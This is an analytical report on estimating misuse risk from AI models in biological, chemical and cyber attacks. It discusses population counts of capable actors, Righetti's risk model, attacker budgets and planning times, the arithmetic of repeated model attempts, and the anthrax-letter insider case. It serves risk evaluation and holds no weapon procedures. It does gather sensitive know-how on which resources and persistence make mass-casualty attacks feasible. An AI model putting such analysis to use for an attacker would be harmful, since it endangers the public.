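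Another possibility is that scientific training makes it rare for one person to have both the skill and the intent to cause mass harm. Violent or unstable people may drop out of a long education, or the education may change them by giving them colleagues, income and a career to lose. Either way, a model that teaches the skill without the years of training would bypass this protection, which is a strong reason to test novices. If training works by filtering people out, those who left partway through could be unusually dangerous, and evaluators should include a partly trained actor. That concern is weaker if training changes people, because those who left would have received some of the benefit.

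The example of pilots is a reason not to rely on either effect. Pilots also go through long professional training, yet they deliberately crash commercial flights at about twenty times the rate at which American adults commit public mass shootings. Crashing a plane takes far less than a month's effort, so the comparison can't give a rate for biologists. But it does suggest that a trained profession can include people who are willing to kill many others when they have ready access to the means.

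If Righetti and the forecasters are right that skilled people are more likely to try, testing only novices would be a mistake. By Righetti's figures, biology PhDs make up roughly 70% of the capable people who would try in a given year without AI. With AI, the total would be much larger, and PhDs would make up about a fifth of it. The most useful test for PhDs would be whether a model can help a trained biologist work outside their own specialty, which is where Endo failed.

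## Estimating how many people fall into each tier

Nobody keeps a list of people who could make a dangerous virus, so analysts take a group of known size, such as PhD holders, and multiply it by an estimate of the share who could do the work. In Righetti's figures, AI shifts most of the risk away from PhDs mainly because it makes a modest share of some much larger groups capable of the work.

### Counting people and judging their skill

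Degrees are the easiest thing to count. The US National Science Foundation surveys new doctorates, and Righetti picked out the fields likely to involve relevant laboratory work. These fields accounted for 2,600 of 10,500 biology doctorates in the 2022 data and 3,600 of 9,800 in the 2019 data, which used different field names. Even the best data therefore require judgement about which specialties to include. Counting doctorates also misses technicians, some of whom have more hands-on practice than a professor.

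Job counts include some of those technicians, but good counts are harder to find outside rich countries. Righetti scaled his US figures up to the world using the number of working researchers, along with wealth, research spending and universities. By most of these measures, the world has between two and seven times as many such people as the United States. He settled on a multiplier of about 3.5 for people with degrees.

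Another method is to search the scientific literature for papers that use a technique and count the authors. This comes closer to measuring demonstrated skill, because someone on each paper used the technique, but the count includes co-authors who didn't work on the experiment and misses company scientists who don't publish. Righetti compared his results with a consultancy's private estimate, which drew on the number of journal articles from different countries. After checking private sources, he raised his count of PhDs from about 100,000 to 150,000. He redacted the comparison, so readers can't judge whether the increase was justified.

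None of these counts gives the share of people who would succeed, so analysts ask experts to estimate it. The twelve experts in CLTR's 2024 report gave highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance of success and novices 0–5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey implied about 11% for PhDs in laboratory biology and 1% for STEM graduates. The two exercises covered slightly different groups, and the survey figures account for people who give up early.

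The number of "capable" people depends heavily on how long the analyst assumes they will keep trying. The median respondent in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Righetti estimates that people who persist for at least a year would account for 63% of the graduates' successes, although he expects only about 8% of those who put in a month to last that long.

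### Esvelt's estimate

Esvelt (2021), in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, estimated that more than 5,000 people with doctorates could make most of the known viruses for which instructions exist. Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was testifying to a committee of the US House of Representatives. He began with the two million or more people worldwide who had earned a doctorate in the life sciences or bioengineering over 30 years. He assumed that one in twenty had any training in growing mammalian cells, and that one in twenty of those were practised enough to follow the instructions successfully:

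2,000,000 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 5,000

He added that a similar number of technicians and students might have the same ability.

Esvelt meant both fractions to be cautious, but neither comes from data, and raising either to one in ten would double the estimate to 10,000. He used another method in his 2022 Senate testimony, which Righetti quotes. US universities award 125 doctorates in virology a year, about a third of the world total, and he thought that at least four times as many people with related degrees had similar skills. That makes at least 500 new experts a year in the United States. Multiplying by three for the world and by 20 years of graduates gives 30,000. The Asterisk interview *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* gives the same figure as the minimum number of people able to assemble an influenza virus. The estimate grew sixfold in about a year, and almost all of the increase must have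 come from the change of method.

Experts mainly disagree about whether general laboratory skill and written instructions are enough. Esvelt argued that, for well-studied viruses, detailed instructions had made the work possible for non-specialists. Some experts interviewed by Righetti thought that even a laboratory biologist with a PhD would struggle with a virus outside their own specialty, which would put the number far below 30,000. Others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources, which would make Esvelt's count far too low. The US National Academies took a middle position in 2018, concluding that the work needs "relatively common cell culture and virus purification skills".

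The thousands of people in Esvelt's estimate would gain access to a credible pandemic weapon only if scientists identified a virus that could cause a new pandemic and published enough about it. He was arguing against that research. In 2021 he put the number of actors who already had such access at zero, as far as anyone knew, though his estimate is easy to misread as the number of people who could start a pandemic today.

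### Righetti's six parameters

Righetti multiplies six numbers to estimate how many deaths to expect each year from epidemics started by lone actors:

- *A* is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to make an attempt.
- *L* is the share who could make a known virus about as complex as influenza in a working laboratory.
- *O* is the share of those people who could also manage the rest of the operation, including getting materials and avoiding detection.
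- *R* is the share who would try in a given year.
- *E* is the chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people.
- *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

The first four differ between groups. Where AI help changes a value, the table gives both.

| | PhDs in laboratory biology | STEM graduates | Everyone else with enough money |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*, people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
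| *L*, laboratory success | 20%, or 40% with AI | 1%, or 11% with AI | 0.1%, or 1% with AI |
| *O*, operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| *R*, attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03, or 0.06 with AI | 0.01, or 0.02 with AI |

For *A*, Righetti started with 2,600 relevant US doctorates a year. He multiplied this by 16 years of graduates, by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. The result is about 87,000, which he rounded to 100,000 and then raised to 150,000. He counted only 16 of the roughly 45 years of graduates in a working life because biology used to produce fewer PhDs and older training may be less relevant.

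*E* is 20% for every group. Righetti put the chance that any known virus could cause an epidemic at 40%, the chance that the attacker would choose such a virus at 50%, and the chance that it would then spread at 80%. These multiply to 16%, which he rounded up. *D* is 2.5 million deaths, based on natural epidemics.

The AI figures describe a hypothetical scenario, not a forecast. Righetti supposed that AI had raised STEM graduates' laboratory success rate by ten percentage points in a trial, and that a panel had judged their AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. The doubling for PhDs and the tenfold rise for everyone else are his guesses about how much such a model would help people outside the trial.

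He left *O* unchanged because he expected two effects to cancel out. Without AI, the few graduates who succeed in the laboratory are unusually able or persistent, so they could probably handle the rest of the operation. With AI, more ordinary people would succeed in the laboratory, which should lower *O*, but the model's help with planning should raise it. An evaluator who tests only laboratory work cannot check whether these effects are equal.

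### Caught or successful?

In Righetti's report, *O* is the share who succeed, but the summary tables mislabel it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". That label would make PhDs more than twice as likely to be stopped as novices, whereas the body of the report calls *O* a success rate and explains that PhDs should do better because they have more plausible reasons for their work. This matches the arithmetic, in which 22,000 of the 33,000 PhDs who could succeed in the laboratory, or 67%, could complete the whole operation.

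Its value for the other two groups is less clear, because Righetti gives 26% in his tables of results, 33% in the executive summary and 50% in the text. The calculations below use 26%.

### The AI scenario by hand

Multiplying *A*, *L* and *O* gives the number of capable people in each group with AI help:

- PhDs: 150,000 × 40% × 67% ≈ 40,000
- STEM graduates: 20 million × 11% × 26% = 572,000
- Everyone else: 200 million × 1% × 26% = 520,000

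The total is about 1.13 million people. Multiplying the size of each group by its attempt rate gives 0.012, 0.034 and 0.010 attempts a year by capable people. Together that is about 0.057 a year, or one attempt about every 18 years. Since 20% of these attempts would start an epidemic, the annual chance of an epidemic is about 1.1%.

Righetti reports 981,000 capable people and an annual chance of 1.05% with AI. Without AI, multiplying the rounded values gives 124,000 people and 0.16%, while he reports 89,000 and 0.15%. The results differ because he ran a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which draws each parameter at random from its range thousands of times and reports the middle of the results. Many of the ranges are lopsided. For example, he puts STEM graduates' laboratory success rate without AI at 1%, with a range from 0.1% to 4%, but the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 0.6%.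 Multiplying the rounded values therefore tends to give a higher count than the simulation.

| | Capable people without AI | Capable people with AI | Share of epidemic risk without AI | Share of epidemic risk with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs | 20,000 | 40,000 | 74% | 21% |
| STEM graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 19% | 60% |
| Everyone else | 52,000 | 520,000 | 6% | 18% |

Without AI, PhDs account for most of the risk even though they are only about a sixth of the capable people, because Righetti gives them a much higher attempt rate. (Using 33% for the other two groups' operational success would lower the PhDs' share of the risk to 70%.) With AI, STEM graduates account for most of the risk. AI makes almost as many people without a science degree capable, but they add less risk because fewer of them would try.

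The simulated risk grows only sevenfold when the capable population grows elevenfold because most of the newly capable people are in groups that are less likely to make an attempt. Counting capable people alone would therefore overstate the increase in risk, unless AI raises those groups' attempt rates by more than Righetti assumed.

### What the reviewers changed

Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five *superforecasters*, people with strong records in forecasting, to make their own estimates with the same model. He chose experts whose published views differed and advised everyone to spend about five hours on the task. Participants could depart from the model in their final answers and revise those answers after seeing the group's results. The table compares his estimates with the experts' median answers, with 90% intervals in brackets.

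| | Righetti, without AI | Righetti, with AI | Experts, without AI | Experts, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) | 75,000 (20,000–238,000) | 350,000 (50,000–850,000) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–13%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

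Righetti concludes that the expert reviewers' medians were similar to his own. Given how wide the intervals are, that is fair for each column separately, but less so for the difference AI makes, which is what a developer wants to know. His estimate of expected deaths rises sevenfold with AI, while the experts' median rises by 40%, from 5,000 to 7,000. The comparison is rough, because different experts may have given the median estimates with and without AI, but it suggests that the experts expected the same AI capabilities to make much less difference.

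The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning and numbers, which probably drew their answers towards his. Even so, some reviewers gave 90% intervals for the same parameter that didn't overlap.

According to Righetti, the reviewers' typical range spans about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths. His own intervals with and without AI overlap, but much of the uncertainty is about factors the two scenarios share, such as how many PhDs would ever try. A high value for one of these raises both estimates together, so the overlap doesn't mean AI might make no difference.

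GovAI's web page for the report gives Righetti's estimate as a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year and about 10,000 expected deaths. In the report itself, 0.1% and 0.6% are the medians of the eleven reviewers, so anyone citing the results should check which version the numbers come from.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The hand calculation makes it easy to see which assumptions matter. Each row below changes one value and leaves the others alone.

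| Change | Annual chance without AI | Annual chance with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1.1% | 7-fold |
| PhDs try ten times as often | 1.2% | 3.3% | Under 3-fold |
| PhDs try a tenth as often | 0.05% | 0.9% | 17-fold |
| AI adds 5 points to STEM graduates' success, not 10 | 0.16% | 0.8% | 5-fold |
| A release starts an epidemic 40% of the time | 0.3% | 2.3% | 7-fold |

The attempt rate for PhDs has the largest effect, and both values in the table are within Righetti's 90% interval. At the high end, the risk without AI is greater than his central estimate of the risk with AI. An uplift trial would measure AI's effect on graduates, but halving that effect changes the total risk much less, so even a precise result would leave the total very uncertain. The trial would be more useful for estimating how many graduates a model makes capable, because that number doesn't depend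 on anyone's willingness to attack.

The danger can also grow while the number of capable people stays the same. In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI or other technology helps people identify a more dangerous virus as well as make one. The number of capable people remains at 981,000, but he raises the chance that a release causes an epidemic from 20% to 30% and the deaths from such an epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. Expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. The experts' median rises more steeply, from 7,000 to 68,000, so they seem to have worried less about AI increasing the number of capable people than about it giving those people a more dangerous virus.

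## Money, time and equipment in an actor profile

Righetti's count of potential attackers includes only people with enough money to make an attempt, so he had to decide how much was enough. An evaluator writing an actor profile must decide this too, along with how long the actor will keep trying and what equipment they already have. Records of past attackers are a decent guide to cheap, conventional attacks but a poor guide to anything more ambitious. Most of these records also predate the option of spending money to run an AI model on the same problem repeatedly until one answer works.

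### What attackers have spent

Most terrorist attacks cost very little. Oftedal (2015), in *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, used court documents and media reports to estimate what 40 jihadist cells spent on plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013.

| Estimated cost | Number of plots |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet spent when the plot was disrupted | 3 |
| Under $100 | 3 |
| $100–$1,000 | 4 |
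| $1,000–$10,000 | 20 |
| $10,000–$20,000 | 5 |
| Over $20,000 | 3 |
| Unknown | 2 |

The three most expensive plots were the Madrid train bombings of 2004, a planned attack on a Christmas market in Strasbourg in 2000, and a bombing campaign in France in 1995 and 1996. ICCT (2017), a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, also found that the vast majority of attacks in Europe did not need large sums.

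The totals are low partly because Oftedal included travel, training, weapons and workshop rent, but not the attackers' food and housing. Many cells also used training camps that larger organizations had paid for. If police stopped a plot, she counted only the money already spent, which leaves out some of the most ambitious plans. Dhiren Barot, who led a cell plotting attacks in Britain and the United States, expected a radiological "dirty bomb" to cost about $128,000, but the plot got no further than planning.

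Attackers' spending is also a poor measure of what they could have afforded. The cell that tried to bomb London and Glasgow airport in 2007 had an income of about $24,000 over three months of preparation and probably spent around $15,000. But money does sometimes limit attackers, especially those who want something unusual. Oftedal found references to money troubles in almost a third of her cases. She also cites documents from a hideout of Jemaah Islamiyah, a South-East Asian militant group, which showed that the group had dropped several plans for lack of funds, including one for a chemical factory.

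More money did not make the cells in Oftedal's study more likely to carry out an attack. Of the cells that paid for everything themselves, 53% carried out their plots, compared with 21% of those with outside support. The self-financed plots were generally simpler and involved fewer people, and the cells had no financial links to known terrorists that police could follow. An evaluator who raises an actor's budget should therefore ask where the extra money comes from, because a backer is another person who might expose the plot.

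The September 11 attacks cost far more than any of the European plots. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, the plotters spent between $400,000 and $500,000, and al-Qaeda provided nearly all of it. The main expenses inside the United States were flight training, travel and living costs. This total includes the living costs that Oftedal left out but excludes the training camps, because they existed independently of the plot.

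The figures for larger programmes are rougher. Righetti takes the state costs below from Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* and does not say which year's prices they are in.

| Actor | Estimated spending | Price year |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 plotters | $400,000–$500,000 | Dollars of the time (about $900,000 after inflation) |
| South Africa | $30 million | Not stated |
| Aum Shinrikyo | About $60 million | Adjusted for inflation |
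| Iraq | $80 million | Not stated |
| United States | $700 million | Not stated |
| Soviet Union | $35 billion | Not stated |

Without the price years, it is unclear whether Aum or South Africa spent more. Aum's reported figure is twice South Africa's, but US prices have roughly tripled since the mid-1980s. If the South African figure is in dollars of that period, it would be about $90 million today, well above Aum's total. The estimates for Aum also conflict. Zhang puts the cult's sarin programme alone at $69 million in 2026 dollars, which is more than Righetti's figure for all the cult's weapons of mass destruction.

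These totals also paid for very different things. *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981-1995* (Gould, 2006) describes a programme that worked on incapacitating agents, covert assassination weapons and protective equipment for troops. Its $30 million is therefore not an estimate of the cost of a mass-casualty weapon, and neither is the Soviet Union's $35 billion, which paid for a huge programme with many facilities. A profile of a state actor needs a goal as well as a budget, because a sum that is ample for one goal could be far too small for another.

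### How long they planned

Zhang takes his planning times from the American Terrorism Study, a database of 1,360 cases between 1980 and 2016. Only 272 of them had usable dates:

| Planning time | Share of dated cases |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 days | A quarter |
| 21–95 days | A quarter |
| 96–285 days | A quarter |
| 286 days or more | A quarter |

About 5% of the attackers planned for less than a day, and 98% of the cases ended within three years. Zhang writes that the middle half of cases took between 20 and about 95 days, but his quartiles give a range of 20 to 285 days. An evaluator who copied the shorter range would set the time limit at three months, when half of the attackers were still planning.

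Researchers could not determine when planning began in four-fifths of the cases, and it is hard to say which way this skews the results. The undated cases may include both spontaneous attacks that involved no preparation and long-planned attacks whose early preparations were hidden. The results also depend on how planning is defined. Lone attackers in a study that Righetti cites averaged 1,900 days from first preparations to arrest, whereas almost all the dated cases in the database ended within 1,100 days. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the two studies count from different starting points.

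For cyberattacks, Zhang uses figures from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders stay in a network before someone detects them. The median in 2025 was 14 days. About 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less, and about 12% lasted more than six months. These figures leave out everything the attacker did before breaking in. They also depend on the defender, because better detection shortens the stay even when the attacker is just as patient.

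### How Zhang turns the records into tiers

Zhang's method of looking for clusters in past spending works reasonably well up to $50,000, because most of Oftedal's plots fall in that range. Above that, he has only a few examples. His main example is the September 11 attacks for the tier from $50,000 to $1 million, the Conti group's ransomware campaigns for the tier from $1 million to $10 million, and Aum Shinrikyo for the tier above $10 million.

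One or two cases are too few to form a cluster, so the upper boundaries come mostly from round numbers and price checks. Zhang calls only the top tier preliminary, but the two below it seem nearly as uncertain. The top tier also has no upper limit, so it includes both South Africa and the Soviet Union, although by these estimates the Soviet Union spent more than a thousand times as much. An evaluator concerned with states would have to divide that tier further or state an actual sum.

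The time tiers have a similar problem, since none of their boundaries matches a boundary between the quartiles. This is fine if the scale is only meant to be convenient, but nothing in the data suggests that an attacker's abilities change at the tier boundaries. The scale also stops too early for biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, a science graduate's chance of success doubled between six months and a year of effort, yet six months, a year and Aum's five years all fall in Zhang's top tier.

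His records mostly cover people who chose guns, knives and bombs, and they show how much money and patience those attacks required. Someone set on a biological weapon would need more patience than most of these people had, so the median planning time of about three months is probably too short for an evaluator to use in that actor's profile.

### Equipment in hand and equipment for sale

Zhang grades infrastructure and financial capacity separately because having a laboratory is different from having the money to build one. Someone with a working laboratory can try a model's suggestion immediately. Someone with the same value in cash has to find premises, buy equipment and get it working, which may take up months of the time allowed in the profile. Some materials are not openly for sale at any price. Paying for a facility doesn't guarantee that it will work either; Aum's sarin factory never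 produced any sarin.

A profile that includes both a laboratory and $1 million should specify whether the actor must pay for the laboratory out of that money. Otherwise, two evaluators could read the same profile and assume very different budgets. Zhang notes that evaluators often report learning from their own work that they needed to define such resource assumptions.

His infrastructure tiers are based on access, control and scale, and lacking any one of these can stop an actor who has the other two. A graduate student may have *access* to restricted equipment without controlling it, since colleagues can see the work and the university can lock the student out. A wealthy amateur with a private workshop has *control*, because nobody else can shut it, but suppliers may refuse to sell them what a university could order. A small company could have access and control but lack the *scale* to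 make much of anything. Scale matters more for a chemical weapon, whose effect depends on the quantity, than for a disease that spreads by itself.

A wealthy amateur has no clear place on Zhang's scale, because they fall in the lowest tier by access and the third by control. Recording access, control and scale separately would be clearer but would make the profile longer.

### From a budget to a number of attempts

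Suppose a model completes some harmful task in only 5% of attempts. A developer might call that a failing score. But the actor can run the model again, and the budget determines how many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

At *p* = 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and fifty give 92%.

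An evaluator can run the calculation backwards to get a difficulty bar for the test, the success rate at which the result becomes concerning for a particular actor. If the evaluator is worried about an actor with an even chance of succeeding, the bar is the value of *p* at which the formula equals one half, or 1 − 0.5^(1/*k*). For illustration, the table assumes that an attempt costs $20.

| Budget for using the model | Attempts | Success rate per attempt that gives an even chance |
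|---|---|---|
| $200 | 10 | 6.7% |
| $1,000 | 50 | 1.4% |
| $10,000 | 500 | 0.14% |
| $50,000 | 2,500 | 0.03% |

A 1% success rate would be below the threshold for an actor with $1,000 and far above it for one with $10,000. The same score could therefore count as safe or unsafe depending on which of Zhang's two lowest financial tiers the evaluator chooses.

All this assumes that the actor can recognize a success. That is easy in some computer tasks, because the program either runs or doesn't, but a written plan for laboratory work can't be checked this way. If an actor has fifty plans and can't tell which two or three are correct, the chance of picking a correct one is about 5%, no better than with a single plan. A trained actor could discard many of the bad plans by reading them, so the same budget is more useful to an expert than to a novice.

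The actor also has to be able to continue after each failure. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 10% chance of ending the whole effort, through an arrest, an injury or a loss of nerve. The chance of succeeding within fifty attempts then falls from 92% to about 34%, and further attempts hardly raise it. A wrong answer on a laptop has almost no consequences, but a failed experiment or a detected intrusion may end the plot.

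The attempts may also not be independent, because a model that lacks a crucial piece of knowledge may fail in the same way every time. If the 5% is an average over many tasks, half of which the model can never do and half of which it does 10% of the time, then fifty attempts at a randomly chosen task would produce at least one success about 50% of the time. An evaluator can check for this by running each task many times and reporting the results by task, instead of running many tasks once and averaging.

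### Testing with a large enough budget

A test with fewer attempts than the actor could make may miss the danger. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, there is a 60% chance that ten attempts will all fail, but an actor who makes fifty will very probably succeed at least once.

An evaluator who sees only failures needs about 4.3 times as many attempts as the actor can make before being 95% confident that the actor's chance of success is below one half. The multiple is the logarithm of 0.05 divided by the logarithm of 0.5, so it is the same for every budget. Reaching that confidence for an actor with $1,000 would cost about $4,300 per task, which is affordable, but it would cost about $216,000 for an actor with $50,000 and $43 million for one with $10 million. Evaluators can save money by giving credit for partial progress or by testing each step separately, but then they have to make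 assumptions about how the steps combine.

Money can also buy longer attempts. Developers charge for models by the *token*, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. With a larger token budget, a model can reason for longer, try more approaches and correct more mistakes. Zhang reports that the UK AI Security Institute found higher success rates on cyber tasks when it allowed more tokens. Earlier evaluations had used small budgets, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with a model's help. In the formula, a larger token budget can raise *p* as well as *k*.

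This finding may not apply to biology, where checking an answer often requires physical work. Zhang quotes an April 2026 price of $3 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. At that price, $1,000 buys over 300 million tokens, before counting the cost of input. That is about 2,500 books of text, more than anyone would read for laboratory advice. An actor who has to judge every answer personally is therefore limited by time and knowledge long before money. The token budget matters much more when software can check the answers or when an AI agent carries out the task itself.

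### Cheaper AI and the cost of physical work

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly, so an actor with a fixed budget becomes more capable each year. Part of the reason is that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run for only the cost of computing, follow closely behind the best paid models. Zhang cites an estimate that they trail by six months to a year. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model at the time on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology.

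In a hypothetical case, an actor has $1,000, an attempt costs $20 now, the price halves every year, and the model succeeds in 1% of attempts.

| | Attempts for $1,000 | Chance of success if the model stays the same | Chance if its success rate also doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 | 39% | 39% |
| In one year | 100 | 63% | 87% |
| In two years | 200 | 87% | Over 99% |

The model in the third column hasn't improved at all. This matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall the weights after release. Such a model could be judged acceptable for an actor with $1,000 in a test based on today's prices, and that judgment could be out of date within a year or two. Developers of these models should test against the number of attempts the actor could afford later, even though that means forecasting prices.

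Adjusting budgets for ordinary inflation does not account for how much more AI the same money buys over time. Inflation of a few per cent a year turns $1,000 into about $1,030, while the amount of AI that the money buys may have doubled. A profile would stay accurate for longer if it stated the computing budget as a number of attempts or tokens on a named model, with a date, and used dollars for everything else.

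Physical work is unlikely to become cheaper as quickly as AI. Some laboratory services have, such as DNA sequencing, but rent and wages don't follow the price of computing, and faster models don't make cells grow faster. Suppose a laboratory attempt uses $2,000 of materials and $20 of AI. A budget of $20,000 pays for nine attempts, and would pay for ten if the AI were free.

Time is a separate limit. An AI agent can make fifty attempts in parallel overnight, but someone with one small laboratory mostly has to make them in sequence. If each attempt takes two weeks, six months allows about 13. At a 5% success rate, that gives a 49% chance of at least one success, however much money is left. AI could still make a large difference by raising the success rate of each attempt. If the rate rose from 5% to 15%, the same 13 attempts would give an 88% chance.

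Evaluators should give an actor separate budgets for computing and physical work, each with its own limit on attempts. The computing budget for a task done entirely on a computer may need revising with every new model. In laboratory work, the number of attempts an actor can make changes slowly, so the evaluator can concentrate on how much the model improves each one.

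## Insiders with credentials and legitimate access

An insider can do physical work with almost no money because an employer has already paid for the laboratory. Access comes with the job or credentials, regardless of skill, so a technician with a key to a secure laboratory is an insider, unlike a brilliant virologist who is between jobs.

Writers on AI risk use "insider" for two kinds of people. One is a scientist or administrator who might misuse a workplace's materials, equipment or systems, perhaps with a model's help. The other is an employee of an AI company who might steal a model but have no use for it. Google DeepMind distinguishes between the two in its safety framework, which Zhang quotes, reasoning that the people who would gain most from a model's help with CBRN weapons, those with low to medium resources, are unlikely to pose a serious theft threat at the level of RAND's OC3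 groups. An employee could still give a stolen model to a scientist with a laboratory, who could then use it without the developer's monitoring.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax bacteria to American journalists and politicians. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), at least 22 people fell ill and five died, two of them postal workers. Letters went to NBC News, the *New York Post*, and senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Another letter apparently reached a media company in Florida, but nobody found it. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and a contaminated mail centre in New Jersey stayed shut for more than three years.

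The notes in the letters were written to look like the work of Islamist extremists. Those sent to the media told the reader to take penicillin, and those sent to the senators named anthrax, so the sender may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible. If so, the death toll understates the harm the sender could have caused.

At first, investigators could not tell whether they were looking for a state, a terrorist organization or one person. They drew up a profile based on scientific ability, laboratory access to the strain, links to Princeton (where the sender had posted the letters) and possible motive. They considered more than 1,000 people, including Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland and had almost unrestricted access to the strain there. By August 2002 the public knew he was under suspicion.

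In 2007 genetic analysis led the FBI to a single flask at the same laboratory. Hatfill had never had access to the rooms that held it, and the FBI ruled him out. Bruce Ivins, who had spent more than 20 years on anthrax vaccines, had created the flask and looked after it.

The rest of the case against Ivins was circumstantial. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which he rarely did at other times, and could not explain why. He had the skill and the equipment. His vaccine programme was in trouble, and it revived after the attacks. He had been obsessed for decades with a sorority that had offices near the mailbox. Investigators also concluded that nobody else with access to the flask could have carried out the attacks.

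Ivins's expertise also gave him a role in the investigation. According to the US Department of Justice, he sent health authorities implausible explanations for the first victim's illness and gave the FBI questionable samples from his flask. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

### Doubts about the evidence

The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), an independent review that the FBI had requested, agreed that the FBI had identified the right strain but found the link to the flask weaker than the government had stated. The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, and the FBI had not rigorously explored whether the same mutations could have arisen independently. Even if the flask was the source, someone had to do further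 laboratory work to produce the material in the letters.

The reviewers took no position on whether Ivins was guilty, and the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) notes that they had not seen classified material. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) was more favorable about the laboratory work. It judged the genetic tests generally valid but criticized the FBI for having no common framework for developing them. PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* also quotes GAO's criticism that the significance of using genetic mutations to trace a sample's origin was "not clear".

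The National Research Council found no scientific basis for estimating the sender's skill or preparation time, which could have been anywhere from a few days to several months. This finding is less famous but matters more for actor profiles, because it means the usual description of the attacker as a world-class expert depends on the attacker having been Ivins.

It is probably safer to conclude that the sender was an insider than that it was this particular insider. The strain came from a single dead cow in Texas in 1981 and had since been shared among research laboratories, so whoever sent the letters probably worked in one or knew someone who did. However, samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme gave inconsistent signs of the same strain, and the reviewers wanted them studied further.

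### Missed warnings

A court-ordered panel of psychiatrists and other specialists later examined how Ivins had kept his job. CBS News' *Panel* reports its findings, which mostly concern people who failed to follow up. Ivins had a long psychiatric history that would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance, and so from working with anthrax. He left it off his annual medical forms, but he named a psychiatrist he had seen and signed several waivers of medical privacy. Background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. The army granted him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters. In his last months at the laboratory, many colleagues watched him deteriorate and did not report it.

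The panel worked from the FBI's conclusion that Ivins was guilty, and knowing the outcome makes warning signs much easier to see. According to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of the panel's members believed that a "bioterrorist profile" exists, by which they meant a psychological profile. An actor profile based on skills and access can still describe what such a person could do, but it can't identify them from a staff list.

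Dangerous insiders are hard to pick out because they are so rare. If 10,000 people have access to dangerous materials and one of them intends harm, a check that catches 90% of such people and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would flag about 200 innocent people and at most one dangerous one. Those 200 would be wrongly suspected, as Hatfill was. Following up on warning signs already in someone's file is cheaper and does less damage, but it works only if the file contains some.

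Figures on how often insiders do harm are of little use here. NTI's *Risky Business* cites a Carnegie Mellon estimate that insiders carried out about 43% of data breaches. This is a share of discovered breaches, so it can't be converted into a rate per employee, and most people who copy a customer database would never misuse a pathogen. Deliberate crashes by airline pilots are a closer comparison, since they at least involve trusted people killing others with their employer's equipment.

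### One person with an institution's equipment

On the government's account, Ivins would be roughly P5 (masterly knowledge), C1 (no accomplices), I2 (restricted facilities that someone else controls) and F1 (next to no money) on Zhang's grid. His preparation time could fall anywhere from T2 to T4. This profile is close to Zhang's own example of a radicalized researcher, but with more knowledge. Averaging the grades would understate the threat by making Ivins an actor of middling capability. His supposed attack killed five people, while Aum Shinrikyo's far better-funded biological programme is not known to have injured anybody.

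The infrastructure grade is especially misleading. Zhang puts insider positions in the second tier, below facilities an actor owns, so a private garage workshop could rank above a government biodefence laboratory. An employer can withdraw an insider's access, but the army did not withdraw Ivins's access to the strain until November 2007, six years after the letters were sent.

Developers' frameworks mostly leave out insiders with legitimate access. The passages Zhang collected from twelve of them describe CBRN actors with degrees, skills, resources or colleagues, but none with a job in a laboratory. Microsoft's comes closest, with "an existing expert" who has PhD-level education. An expert working alone has too much skill to count as OpenAI's novice and lacks the colleagues of Anthropic's well-resourced team.

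Population estimates can miss insiders too. Righetti's count of biology PhDs leaves out those who couldn't afford the equipment, although some of them presumably use that equipment at work. He also says anthrax needs a separate analysis, so the most detailed estimate of the risk from individuals doesn't cover the leading case of a suspected insider.

### What a model could add

Zhang notes that an actor with deep expertise needs only marginal help from AI to carry out complex operations. This could mean that a model hardly matters to such a person, or that a little help from one is enough to make them dangerous. Righetti assumes that AI raises a PhD biologist's chance of success in the laboratory by 20 percentage points and a science graduate's by only 10, which points towards the second interpretation. But his figure for biologists is a guess, and his biologist is not necessarily an insider.

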